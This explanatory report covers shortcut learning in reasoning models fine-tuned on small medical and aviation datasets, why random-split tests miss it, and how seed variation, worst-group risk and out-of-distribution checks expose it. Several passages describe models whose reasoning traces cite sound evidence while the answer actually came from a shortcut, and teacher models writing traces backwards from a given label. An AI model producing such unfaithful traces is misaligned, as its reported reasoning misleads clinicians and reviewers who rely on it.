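# Shortcut learning in reasoning models trained for narrow high-stakes work, and how to detect it before deployment

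## Reasoning models trained on specialised data, and the checks they pass

A reasoning model is a language model, sometimes with image input, trained to write intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. Developers adapt such models to narrow work, such as diagnosis or aircraft maintenance, by training them further on a few hundred or a few thousand examples from the field. They then test the model on examples they held back. A model can pass that test by relying on a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right answer in that collection of data but fails elsewhere. Coming to depend on such a cue is called shortcut learning.

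In one invented case, a hospital trains a model to read a chest X-ray and a referral note and say whether the patient has pneumonia. Patients too ill to stand are X-rayed in bed by a machine that prints "portable" on the image, and many of them do have pneumonia. In another, a flight school trains a model to identify a fault from a pilot's complaint and a summary of engine readings. Most of its cases of broken baffles (metal sheets that steer cooling air over the cylinders) came from one workshop, which puts its own code at the top of every report. Either model could score well by using only the "portable" label or the workshop code.

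### Two ways of specialising a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model to reproduce example outputs. For a reasoning model, each example is usually a worked answer, which contains the X-ray and note, a trace that goes through the findings, and then the diagnosis. At each point in the example, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and training adjusts the model to make the word that actually comes next more probable. Experts can write the worked answers, but their time is expensive. According to *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026), many developers have a stronger model write them instead. *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (2025) warns that if nobody checks those traces, they can read fluently and still contain logical flaws.

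Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only questions with known answers. The model writes several attempts at a question, each with its own trace. A program compares each final answer with the known one and rewards the attempts that match. Training then makes similar attempts, including their traces, more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised the method with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which based its accuracy reward on the final answer alone and used a second reward only for format. In the pneumonia case, the program would check only the yes-or-no answer, not how the model reached it.

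Developers often run supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did this with R1, starting with thousands of worked examples, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the recipe the field's de facto reference. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, found that the combination beat either method alone on medical questions. Others use only one of the methods. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Med-RLVR*, went straight to reinforcement learning on medical exam questions. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) treats the two as alternatives for training a model to keep small drones apart. The untuned model chose the desired action 27% of the time, reinforcement learning raised that to 53%, and supervised fine-tuning did better than both.

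### Why the datasets are small

Ten thousand training examples is a lot in this kind of work. Thapa and colleagues used 7,627 questions for reinforcement learning, and *AeroTherm-GPT* (2026), on the engineering of thermal protection systems, reports 8,500 worked traces. *LLM-YOLOMS* (2025), on wind-turbine maintenance, reports a fine-tuning dataset of only 42 question-answer pairs, split 8:2. The split leaves about eight pairs for checking the model, so one answer changes the score by about twelve points.

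Expert time and privacy both limit the data available for training medical models. *Beyond Distillation* (2025) describes medical reasoning traces as costly whether people write them or a commercial model supplies them. *Fine-Tuning LLMs on Small Medical Datasets* (2025) points out that hospitals cannot send some records to outside services, and *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) uses synthetic patient text partly because of privacy.

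Faults are rare in aviation. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) describes real fault samples from aero-engines as "extremely scarce". In *LiteInception*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) began with flight-school records of Cessna 172s covering 36 types of maintenance issue and kept the 19 that had enough flights. Labelling is hard too. For *CAMB*, a benchmark for civil aviation maintenance, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) built 50 fault trees from real troubleshooting cases. They noted that more than one chain of deductions can validly lead to the same fault, so an expert has to judge whether a model's answer is right.

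### What a random split measures

The usual test is an in-domain check, which uses held-out cases from the same source as the training data. Most often the developer splits one dataset at random. *Med-RLVR* used 10,178 exam questions for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. Wei and colleagues split their flights 80/20.

Because the split is random, the training and held-out parts contain much the same mix of patients, machines, workshops and years. The held-out score therefore estimates accuracy on new cases only if the mechanisms that generate and sample the data both stay identical, an assumption that Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) state in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. The check catches a model that fits only its training cases, but it cannot catch reliance on the word "portable", which predicts pneumonia just as well among the held-out patients.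 Many models can score equally well on such a check and still behave differently elsewhere, which is known as underspecification.

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced a model's training data and the conditions in which people use the model. Cases from the changed conditions are called out-of-distribution, and performance on them can fall sharply. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026), 112 configurations of a sensor model had a median precision of 0.992 on a random split, 0.797 on devices absent from training and 0.532 on people absent from training. Among the 83 configurations that did best on the random split, higher scores there went with lower scores on new devices and new people. Splitting by time had a milder effect in *Aeolus* (2025), a flight-delay dataset, where the AUC (a measure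 of ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was on average 0.057 higher with random splits than with splits that kept future data out of training. None of these are reasoning models and neither result identifies a shortcut, but they give a sense of how much a random split can overstate a model's performance.

### Telling a shortcut from other failures

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is meant to test, and it may not predict the answer elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues place rules built on shortcuts between two other kinds. An overfitted rule works on the training cases but fails on held-out ones, while the intended rule works on both and in new conditions. A shortcut rule passes the held-out test but fails when conditions change. Their best-known medical case resembles the invented one above. An image classifier detected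 pneumonia well at several hospitals but badly at new ones, because it had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. They add that collecting more data does not by itself remove opportunities for shortcuts.

Spurious generalisation means applying a rule that fits the training domain to new cases where the rule is wrong. The rule need not depend on an incidental detail such as a workshop code. Suppose the flight school's model learns that one hot cylinder means a broken baffle, and this is true of the school's own engines. On an engine with a different cooling layout, the same reading may mean something else, so the model could draw the wrong conclusion despite using the right instrument. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on aircraft emergencies, found a related error, in which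 general knowledge about flying did not match the handbook for the particular aircraft. The misapplied rule in that case was too general, whereas a narrowly trained model's rule would be too specific to its training domain.

A fall in accuracy is not enough to show that a model uses a shortcut. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes one way to show it in models that write out their steps. A planted signal agreed with the answer throughout training. At test time, the format stayed the same but the signal no longer tracked the answer, and the test measured how often the model's output matched the signal. In one version, the signal was a value the model could copy from its trace; in another, it was whether the answer fell at an even or odd position in the trace. The models' outputs still frequently matched the signal. The tasks are artificial, but the results demonstrate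 a shortcut because the wrong answers are the ones the signal predicts.

Several other failures can look the same from outside. The table sets them out for the pneumonia model.

| Failure | What the model does | Score on held-out patients | What would set it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Answers according to the "portable" marking | High | The answer changes with the marking while the lungs stay the same |
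| Memorisation | Reproduces the diagnoses of training patients | Low | Success stops at cases from the training set |
| Leakage | Benefits from test patients who were also in the training set | High, but misleading | The score falls once the overlapping patients are gone |
| Missing skill | Fails to recognise pneumonia on the image | Low, unless easy cases fill the test | Errors persist with or without the marking |
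| Changed population | Reads the lungs as well as before, at a clinic where pneumonia is rarer | High | Error rates among the sick and among the healthy stay the same |

Leakage is common enough to be a practical worry. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) defines leakage as any feature of a test that gives a model information it should not have, and contamination as the narrower case in which the test questions themselves are in the training material. Thapa and colleagues found contamination in published medical training sets. The training set for a model called MedReason included questions from two benchmarks, and the set for another, m1, included questions from a third. They retrained the models on cleaned data before comparing them.

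Memorisation is harder to separate from shortcuts when nobody knows exactly what a model was trained on. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, separated the two for general language tasks. Their main benchmark, MNLI, gives two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Models keep much of their accuracy on it even when every noun is deleted. If memorisation explained this, models should keep more accuracy on items whose text occurs in the pre-training data. If the explanation were cues, such as a "not" in the second sentence, they should keep more on items that a classifier can solve from the second sentence alone, and this advantage should disappear when the cue words are removed. The evidence favoured cues. Only 7 of 80 comparisons between items in the pre-training data and items outside it showed a difference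 clearly distinguishable from zero, and those differences were not all in the same direction. On 368 newly written items that could not have been in any model's training data, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on items that imitated MNLI's style than on items written to avoid its cues.

Seven of those eight models answered directly, while the eighth, Grok 4.7, reasons first. On the older benchmarks, with nouns removed, Grok 4.7 kept 38% of its above-chance performance on ANLI, a benchmark designed to leave fewer cues, and 43% on MNLI. Every other system kept at least one and a half times as much on MNLI as on ANLI. This is only weak evidence that results from direct-answering models may not carry over to models that reason first, because it comes from one model tested on 400 items per task.

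A model can have a good average score and still lack a skill. Thapa and colleagues estimated that only 32.8% of the questions in 11 biomedical benchmarks need complex reasoning, so a model can do respectably by recall. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model, scored 56.9% on the knowledge questions and 44.8% on the reasoning ones. If such a model does worse on real patients, the cause may be that their cases need more reasoning, not that the model relied on a misleading cue.

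When the population changes, a model's verdicts can become less reliable even if its rule is perfectly good. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) distinguishes shifts in the inputs, shifts in how common each answer is, and shifts in the relation between the two. The second kind can be extreme. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 27 of 103 cases at Emory University were malignant, against 447 of 449 in a dataset called iCAD. An imaginary reader who judged 90% of malignant masses and 90% of benign ones correctly in both datasets would have the same overall accuracy in each. However, about 76% of the reader's "malignant" verdicts would be right at Emory, while only about 4% of the "benign" verdicts would be right in the iCAD data.

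Sometimes a model loses accuracy because of a fault in the records. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) examined a model that predicts hospital readmission and found that its accuracy fell by 15.4% in a subgroup comprising 41.8% of the patients at the new hospital. The two hospitals had extracted one input, the patient's previous encounters, in different ways. After that input was corrected, the difference in inputs between the hospitals no longer caused a significant drop in accuracy.

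A fall in accuracy at a new site is a reason to look for a shortcut, but it doesn't prove there is one. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review in which 81% of 86 radiology algorithms lost accuracy on outside data, from a mixture of causes. The same caution applies to language models. In *Med-RLVR*, a model fine-tuned on answers alone matched the reinforcement-learning model on held-out exam questions but trailed it by about 8 points on 818 health questions from another source. Zhang and colleagues think the fine-tuned model "likely relies on spurious correlations and shortcuts". They may be right, but they did not test for any particular cue, and the fine-tuned model, unlike the other, had no room to reason before it answered.

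### Why the failure matters more in high-stakes work

Some errors in these fields are far more harmful than others. As Wei and colleagues stress, a false alarm about an engine means another inspection, while a missed fault can mean an accident. Average accuracy counts both errors equally. It also gives little weight to rare cases, which may be the most dangerous. The smallest fault class in their data made up less than 1% of the flights, so a model could miss every instance and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Shortcuts cause errors in rare cases where the usual cue doesn't hold, such as a patient with pneumonia who walks into the X-ray room or a broken baffle reported by a different workshop.

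A human reviewer may miss the error, because people tend to defer to automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training could consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six written cases. Those given sound suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given suggestions with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

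It is less clear whether a fluent explanation makes this worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people exam problems they could not solve, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Reasoning traces raised the share of answers that people accepted from 57.3% to 64.5%. But each condition had only 25 people, and the accepted answers were wrong slightly less often with a trace than without one. The best clinical evidence counts against the idea. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw step-by-step explanations were the most accurate,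 12.2 percentage points above those with no AI. They followed the AI's wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, a similar rate to radiologists who saw little or no explanation from the AI.

Those radiologists could compare the explanation with the image. A shortcut may be harder to notice, because a trace can describe the lungs sensibly and never mention the marking that determined the answer. Readers often miss omissions. When Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in model reasoning about moral scenarios, readers flagged 69% of the traces with contradictions but only 39% of those with a missing step. A confident tone made readers less likely to flag anything.

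## Why in-domain accuracy cannot tell the right rule from a shortcut

An in-domain check misses a model that reads only the word "portable" and can even score it above a model that reads the lungs. Sorting the held-out cases by whether the shortcut works on them shows why.

### Average risk and worst-group risk

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use a notation that suits the pneumonia model. Each case has an input x and a correct answer y. The input contains the relevant evidence, which here is the state of the lungs, and an incidental attribute a, which here is whether the image carries the "portable" mark. Each combination of attribute and answer forms a group, so there are four groups. The mark agrees with the diagnosis in two of them, marked patients with pneumonia and unmarked patients without it. The other two, unmarked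 patients with pneumonia and marked patients without it, are the conflict cases, in which the mark and the lungs indicate different answers.

A model's risk is its expected loss on a new case. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, the risk is simply the error rate. Write p for a group's share of all cases and r for the model's risk within that group. Then:

average risk = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + p₄r₄

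worst-group risk = the largest of r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄

An in-domain check estimates the average risk. Worst-group accuracy is 1 minus the worst-group risk, and the gap between the two risks measures how much worse the model does on its worst group than it does overall. A group's risk is at most the average risk divided by the group's share of the data. If the average risk and the share are both 5%, that limit is 100%, so the model could be wrong on every case in the group.

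It is easy to train a model that scores well on average but much worse on one group of cases. Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, so that only 56 of 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A fine-tuned image classifier reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few of the blonds were men, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. BERT, an early language model, scored 82.5% and 65.7% on MNLI's sentence pairs, grouped by answer and by whether they contained a negation word. All three models correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training cases in their worst group, so the gap did not show up in their training accuracy either.

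### Two rules at two hospitals

Suppose that at hospital A the mark agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of cases. One model relies only on the mark. Another relies on the cloudy area that pneumonia leaves on the image, and is right 92% of the time regardless of the mark or the hospital. Its errors come from faint or ambiguous images. Hospital A holds back 200 cases to check the models. Hospital B uses whichever X-ray machine is free, so the mark agrees with the diagnosis only half the time there.

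| Cases | Mark rule, correct | Finding rule, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, mark agrees with diagnosis (190) | 190 | about 175 |
| Hospital A, conflict cases (10) | 0 | about 9 |
| Hospital A, all held-out cases (200) | 190 (95%) | 184 (92%) |
| Hospital B, 200 cases | 100 (50%) | 184 (92%) |

A developer who goes by the held-out score will choose the mark rule, which gets 190 cases right, over the finding rule, which gets 184. A larger held-out set from hospital A would only make that choice more certain. The mark rule has an average risk of 5% but a worst-group risk of 100%, while the finding rule has a risk of 8% in every group.

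It is tempting to think that a better model would use both cues and ignore the mark whenever the lungs contradict it. At hospital A that would lower its score. The two rules disagree when the mark is right and the finding rule is wrong, which happens in 0.95 × 0.08 = 7.6% of cases, or when the finding rule is right and the mark is wrong, which happens in 0.05 × 0.92 = 4.6%. The mark therefore wins about 62% of the disagreements, and the most accurate way to combine the two verdicts is to follow the mark every time. (A model that could also tell how clear each image was might do better by trusting the lungs on the clearest ones.)

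D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem a structural failure. The best possible predictor in the training domain has to use the misleading cue, so successful training produces a model that relies on it. One of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already suspected.

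Image classifiers tuned on such data can behave almost exactly like the mark rule. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) selected models by their validation accuracy on datasets with a built-in misleading cue. Some of the selected models had a worst-group accuracy of almost 0% and an accuracy of about 50% when every group counted equally, which is what the mark rule would get at hospital A. The models relied most on the cue when it was simple, such as the brightness of the background.

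### When no case separates the rules

Hospital A's 200 held-out patients include ten conflict cases, all of which the mark rule gets wrong. Someone who sorted the patients by the mark would find them. If the mark instead agreed with the diagnosis in every training and held-out case, the mark rule would score 200 out of 200. Two of the four groups would be empty, and worst-group accuracy over the other two would also be 100%, so no reanalysis of those data could expose the shortcut.

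If the pneumonia were also unmistakable on every image, the finding rule would score 200 too. Nothing in the data would then show which rule the hospital wanted. Which rule the model learned would depend partly on which cue the training method picks up more easily and partly on chance.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes a dataset of images made of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a digit from a street number, a vehicle and a piece of clothing. During training, each tile by itself was enough to give the right answer. Each test kept one tile informative and randomised the other three. A model trained in the standard way learned to use the handwritten digit, which was the easiest cue. It was 99.8% accurate when that tile was informative and about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, when any other tile was.

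Conflict cases in the training data don't necessarily solve the problem, because a large model can follow the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. In 1,000 training cases from hospital A, the mark rule leaves about 50 exceptions to memorise and the finding rule about 80. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, argue that large models tend towards whichever solution needs less memorising, which here would be the mark rule.

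One experiment used 3,000 synthetic cases. A misleading cue, much less noisy than the relevant evidence, agreed with the answer in 90% of them and conflicted with it in the rest. Training gave the conflict cases extra weight. Large models still got about 55% of the worst group wrong in testing, despite making no errors in training, while the best small model got 28.5% wrong. The large models were more accurate on average. Their disadvantage in the worst group disappeared when conflict cases were as common as the rest, or when the cue carried no information. These were simple classifiers on artificial data, but a test on celebrity photographs gave a similar result, with a worst-group error of 25.6% for the smallest network and over 60% for large ones.

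### Identical training, different models

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish structural failure from underspecification. In structural failure, the training data favour the wrong cue, so two models trained in the same way should fail in the same way. In underspecification, the data leave the choice of cue open and many models get the same held-out score, so two models trained in the same way may fail differently.

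This suggests an experiment in which researchers train the same model several times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance details such as the starting values of new layers and the order of the training cases. They first confirm that the models have nearly the same in-domain score, then test whether the models also behave alike when conditions change.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The versions covered three types of network, with five random seeds for each. On the ordinary test, all 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure of how well a model picks out rare events. The suspected shortcut was the hospital's routine for blood tests. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine, a substance in the blood.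 Most patients have it measured in the morning along with many other tests, while patients the staff are worried about have extra measurements at other hours, often with fewer other tests.

The researchers shifted the time of day in the test records, then also removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more widely. Of two versions of the same network that differed only in their seed, one changed its risk estimates far more than the other, and most of the decisions that flipped in one did not flip in the other. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that the edits are imperfect, because kidney function does vary over the day and the other blood tests carry some real information. But a version trained without timestamps did just as well on the ordinary test, so doing well there did not require using the time of day.

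A second experiment used ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The versions differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Their accuracy varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from training than on the 3,712 images of the standard test, by more than the smaller sample would explain (z = 2.47, p = 0.007). Two of the versions predicted probabilities that matched the actual rate of disease about equally well on each of the four familiar cameras, but on the new one, one version's matched much better than the other's. Nobody identified the cue responsible, so the experiment shows underspecification but not a particular shortcut.

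Fine-tuned language models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. Each model's ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90, but the models varied widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between their ratings and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and had little to do with accuracy.

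In a more recent case, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a language-model-based speech recogniser six times on 460 hours of audiobooks, starting each run from identical weights. On held-out audiobooks, the share of words the system got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points between runs. On Common Voice, a different collection of speech, it varied by 8.57 points, and the run that did best on audiobooks did worst. For a model with four times as many parameters, the variation over three runs was 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

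Choosing the seed with the best held-out score is therefore a weak safeguard, and it may not even find the best model for the training domain. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times with the same settings and split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 percentage points on the other, so their lead was almost entirely luck. However, Jordan found real differences between runs when training was unstable or when test conditions differed from those in training.

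None of these models writes a reasoning trace, so the effect could differ in size in reasoning models. The arithmetic of the two hospitals still applies to reasoning models, because the check scores only the final answer.

### A formal definition

Teney and colleagues define the degree of underspecification as a ratio of two volumes. The denominator is the volume of all the models that a given architecture can represent. The numerator is the volume of the largest set of those models in which every model has low risk on both the training and validation data, but any two give different answers on nearly every out-of-distribution case.

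Taken literally, the definition means that the set could never contain three different models when the questions are yes-or-no. If model 1 disagrees with model 2 on nearly every case, and model 2 disagrees with model 3 on nearly every case, then models 1 and 3 must mostly agree. The definition makes more sense as a description of underspecification than as something to calculate, and Teney and colleagues do not calculate it. They train several models at once, penalise them for responding to the same features, and treat the number that still learn the task as a sign of how underspecified the task is. On the four-tile images, four models were enough to cover all four cues.

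They also tried the method on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five Dutch hospitals used for tumour detection. The resulting models varied widely in accuracy at hospitals not included in training, and that accuracy did not correlate with their in-domain accuracy. Teney and colleagues conclude that in-domain performance cannot be used to choose a model for new conditions without further assumptions. In the two-hospital example, nothing in hospital A's data ruled out a hospital B where the mark always agrees with the diagnosis, and there the mark rule would have been the better choice.

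### Evidence that training runs can agree

Seeds do not always make this much difference. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets in which conditions change in realistic ways, for example from one hospital, wildlife camera or software project to another. Each dataset had training data from several such domains and an out-of-distribution validation set, drawn from conditions that differed from both the training and the test data. The researchers used this validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

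On eight of the ten datasets, the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6 points out of distribution, only slightly more than the 2.0 points in distribution. (The other two measured out-of-distribution performance on small subgroups, where scores vary more.) Koh and colleagues suggest that the variety of training domains and the extra validation set may explain the small difference, and they ask when underspecification is a problem. This is a fair challenge to the idea that models with equal in-domain scores will usually get different scores out of distribution.

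Disagreement between seeds is good evidence of underspecification, but agreement doesn't rule out a shortcut. All ten datasets still showed a large drop in performance. On the wildlife photographs, the score fell from 47.0 with familiar cameras to 31.0 with new ones, though the runs were about equally consistent on both. Ten models trained at hospital A might all learn the mark, agree perfectly and fail together at hospital B.

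The Camelyon17 runs were much less consistent. Koh and colleagues trained on three of the hospitals, validated on a fourth and tested on the fifth, which they picked because its images looked the most different. Average accuracy over ten seeds was 93.2% on held-out images from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The standard deviation was 6.4 points at the fifth hospital and 5.2 points in-domain, so these runs don't cleanly show models with equal in-domain accuracy performing differently at a new hospital. Still, some runs did well everywhere, and there was no reliable way to identify them from the training and validation data.

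### What has to be added

The information missing from hospital A's data has to come from data collected under other conditions, or from someone who knows which cues the model should ignore. D'Amour and colleagues recommend requiring more of a model than a good held-out score, such as giving the same prediction when only the time of a blood test changes. They warn against simply averaging many models, because some of them may generalise badly.

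How much accuracy such a requirement sacrifices depends on the problem. There may be no loss if the right rule fits the data as well as the shortcut does, as with the kidney model that did equally well without timestamps. But if the shortcut fits better, the right model will score lower on the usual test. The finding rule scores three points lower than the shortcut at hospital A, and a developer who refuses to give up those three points will reject the rule.

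Data from other places can help with choosing a model, though one extra hospital may not be enough, as Camelyon17 shows. Koh and colleagues generally got equal or better results when they selected models on out-of-distribution data instead of in-domain data. They also cite the opposite finding from DomainBed, a benchmark whose domains are fewer and can differ as much as cartoons and photographs. A validation set is presumably most useful when it resembles the data the model will be used on. Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the images from Camelyon17's fifth hospital and found that accuracy on them predicted accuracy on the rest almost perfectly. But both sets came from the same ten tissue slides, so the result is weaker evidence about accuracy on the hospital's future patients.

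Another option is to change the training objective. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss in the worst group instead of the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that it needs strong limits on how closely the model can fit its training data, because a model that has memorised every case already has almost no loss in any group. With those limits, worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs rose from 60.0% under standard training to 84.6%, and average accuracy fell by less than a point. When Koh and colleagues applied group DRO to Camelyon17 with the training hospitals as the groups, it did not improve accuracy at the fifth hospital. Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example. The bird photographs had labels for their backgrounds, but for the pneumonia model, somebody would first have to suspect the "portable" mark and record which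 images carry it.

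## What a model learns from a small set of worked examples

Nobody can record every incidental detail of a training set, so it helps to know which details a model is likely to use. Neural networks tend to learn the easiest cue first and often learn little else.

### Why easy cues win

The usual training loss on a case is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The gradient of this loss with respect to the model's output score has size 1 − p. Suppose the "portable" mark agrees with the diagnosis in every training case, and the model learns to use it early because it is easy to read. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient from each case shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, leaving the model with almost no training signal to learn what pneumonia looks like in the lungs.

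Other networks behave like the model trained on four-tile images, which relied on the handwritten digit alone. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) found that networks of several designs, trained with several methods, relied only on the simplest cue, and that adding more of the complicated cues did not reduce this reliance. When several cues are equally reliable, networks tend to choose them in a set order, such as colour before orientation, according to *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021). Its explanation is that far more settings of a network's weights produce a rule based on a simple cue, so training is more likely to end at one. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments showing that models can prefer easy features even when harder ones predict the answer better.

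Much of this evidence comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the lack of a general definition of a "feature", which led researchers to build images whose features they could define themselves. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, they proved that the preference for simple features exists in networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) gave a proof for data that no straight boundary can separate, but noted that a thorough theory is still lacking. The preference can also be changed. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) steered a network towards either half of a two-part image by changing the activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input.

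A pretrained model can easily use a cue that it has already learned to recognize. A language model has seen the word "portable" in many sentences, so it needs little further training to use it. A faint cloudy area on an X-ray may require a distinction that the model has never had to draw. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) surveys evidence that networks represent simple, common features more strongly and can suppress complex ones. If so, a model pretrained on many chest X-rays should find the cloudy area easier to use and rely less on the "portable" mark. This is an inference, since none of these experiments fine-tuned a reasoning model.

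### Learning the form of an argument

Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers spreads the loss over every word of each answer. In a 300-word answer about an X-ray, the diagnosis may be a single word. Much of the rest is phrasing that recurs across cases, which the model can learn to predict without using the image.

Even the findings in a trace can come from the shortcut. If most marked patients have pneumonia, most of their worked answers describe a cloudy area, so a model that reads only the mark will learn to describe one. Its trace would then mention the right evidence, although the model didn't use that evidence to reach its answer. Ordinary imitation does nothing to prevent this because, as *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, it treats every word of a trace alike, whether it belongs to a valid step or an unjustified leap.

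Training on reasoning traces can help even when the traces make no sense. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) cites work by Wadhwa and colleagues in which training still helped after the traces were shuffled. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model the group trained only on correct traces still sometimes reached a correct solution through invalid steps.

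### Teachers that already know the answer

When a stronger model, the teacher, writes the worked answers, developers sometimes show it the correct label so that every trace leads to the right answer. In *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025), for example, the teacher receives the label and writes two to five sentences justifying it without stating it. The student, the model being trained, must later answer without the label. The teacher may work backwards from the label, choosing findings that support it and leaving out the rest. The section on medical models describes a chest X-ray model trained on such traces.

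*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) measured this by swapping the correct answer for a wrong one. The teacher followed the wrong answer 59.1% of the time, about 46 percentage points more than chance would explain. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. Traces written with and without the label scored about 92% on automatic measures of similarity, but the comparison kept only cases that the teacher got right unaided, where seeing the label should matter least.

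Singh and colleagues measured the effect in the student model. Their teacher model was given the diagnosis while writing traces for 18,388 rare-disease cases, and it often wrote "ground truth is" followed by the name of the disease. The student learned to write the same phrase. On 2,000 new cases, without being given the diagnosis, it wrote the phrase 33.9% of the time and named the wrong disease in 89.1% of those cases. Its accuracy was 20.5% on cases without the phrase and 2.7% on cases where the phrase named the wrong disease.

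The phrase caused only part of that difference, because a student is more likely to name the wrong disease in a case it would have got wrong anyway. A second student, trained on the same traces with the phrase deleted, scored about 8 points higher on those cases. Over the whole test it scored 19.6%, compared with 17.2% for the first student and 15.5% for the teacher without labels. Even with the phrase deleted, the rest of each trace still came from a teacher that had been given the answer.

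A trace can also be harmful without containing a telltale phrase. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) used one model as both teacher and student. On 100 maths problems, its traces averaged 13,054 tokens (words or pieces of words) and about 183 expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "maybe". When the model could see a full solution, the averages fell to 1,873 tokens and about 9 expressions of doubt.

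Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct traces, either unaided or solution-guided. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition maths exam, fell from 54.8% to 51.0% with the unaided traces and to 20.2% with the solution-guided ones. They attribute the larger drop to the model learning a confident style that only makes sense for someone who has seen the solution. The guided traces were also much shorter, which could have lowered the score by itself. In a separate experiment, however, penalising expressions of doubt during reinforcement learning also lowered performance, though by less.

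An in-domain check could miss the harm done by training on a small set of examples. Kim and colleagues note that training with a solution-guided teacher raised accuracy and shortened answers on a chemistry dataset with only six types of question, split 90/10 between training and testing. In their maths experiments with the same kind of teacher, a model trained on a small set improved quickly on the training problems, but the smaller the set, the more the model lost on other maths tests.

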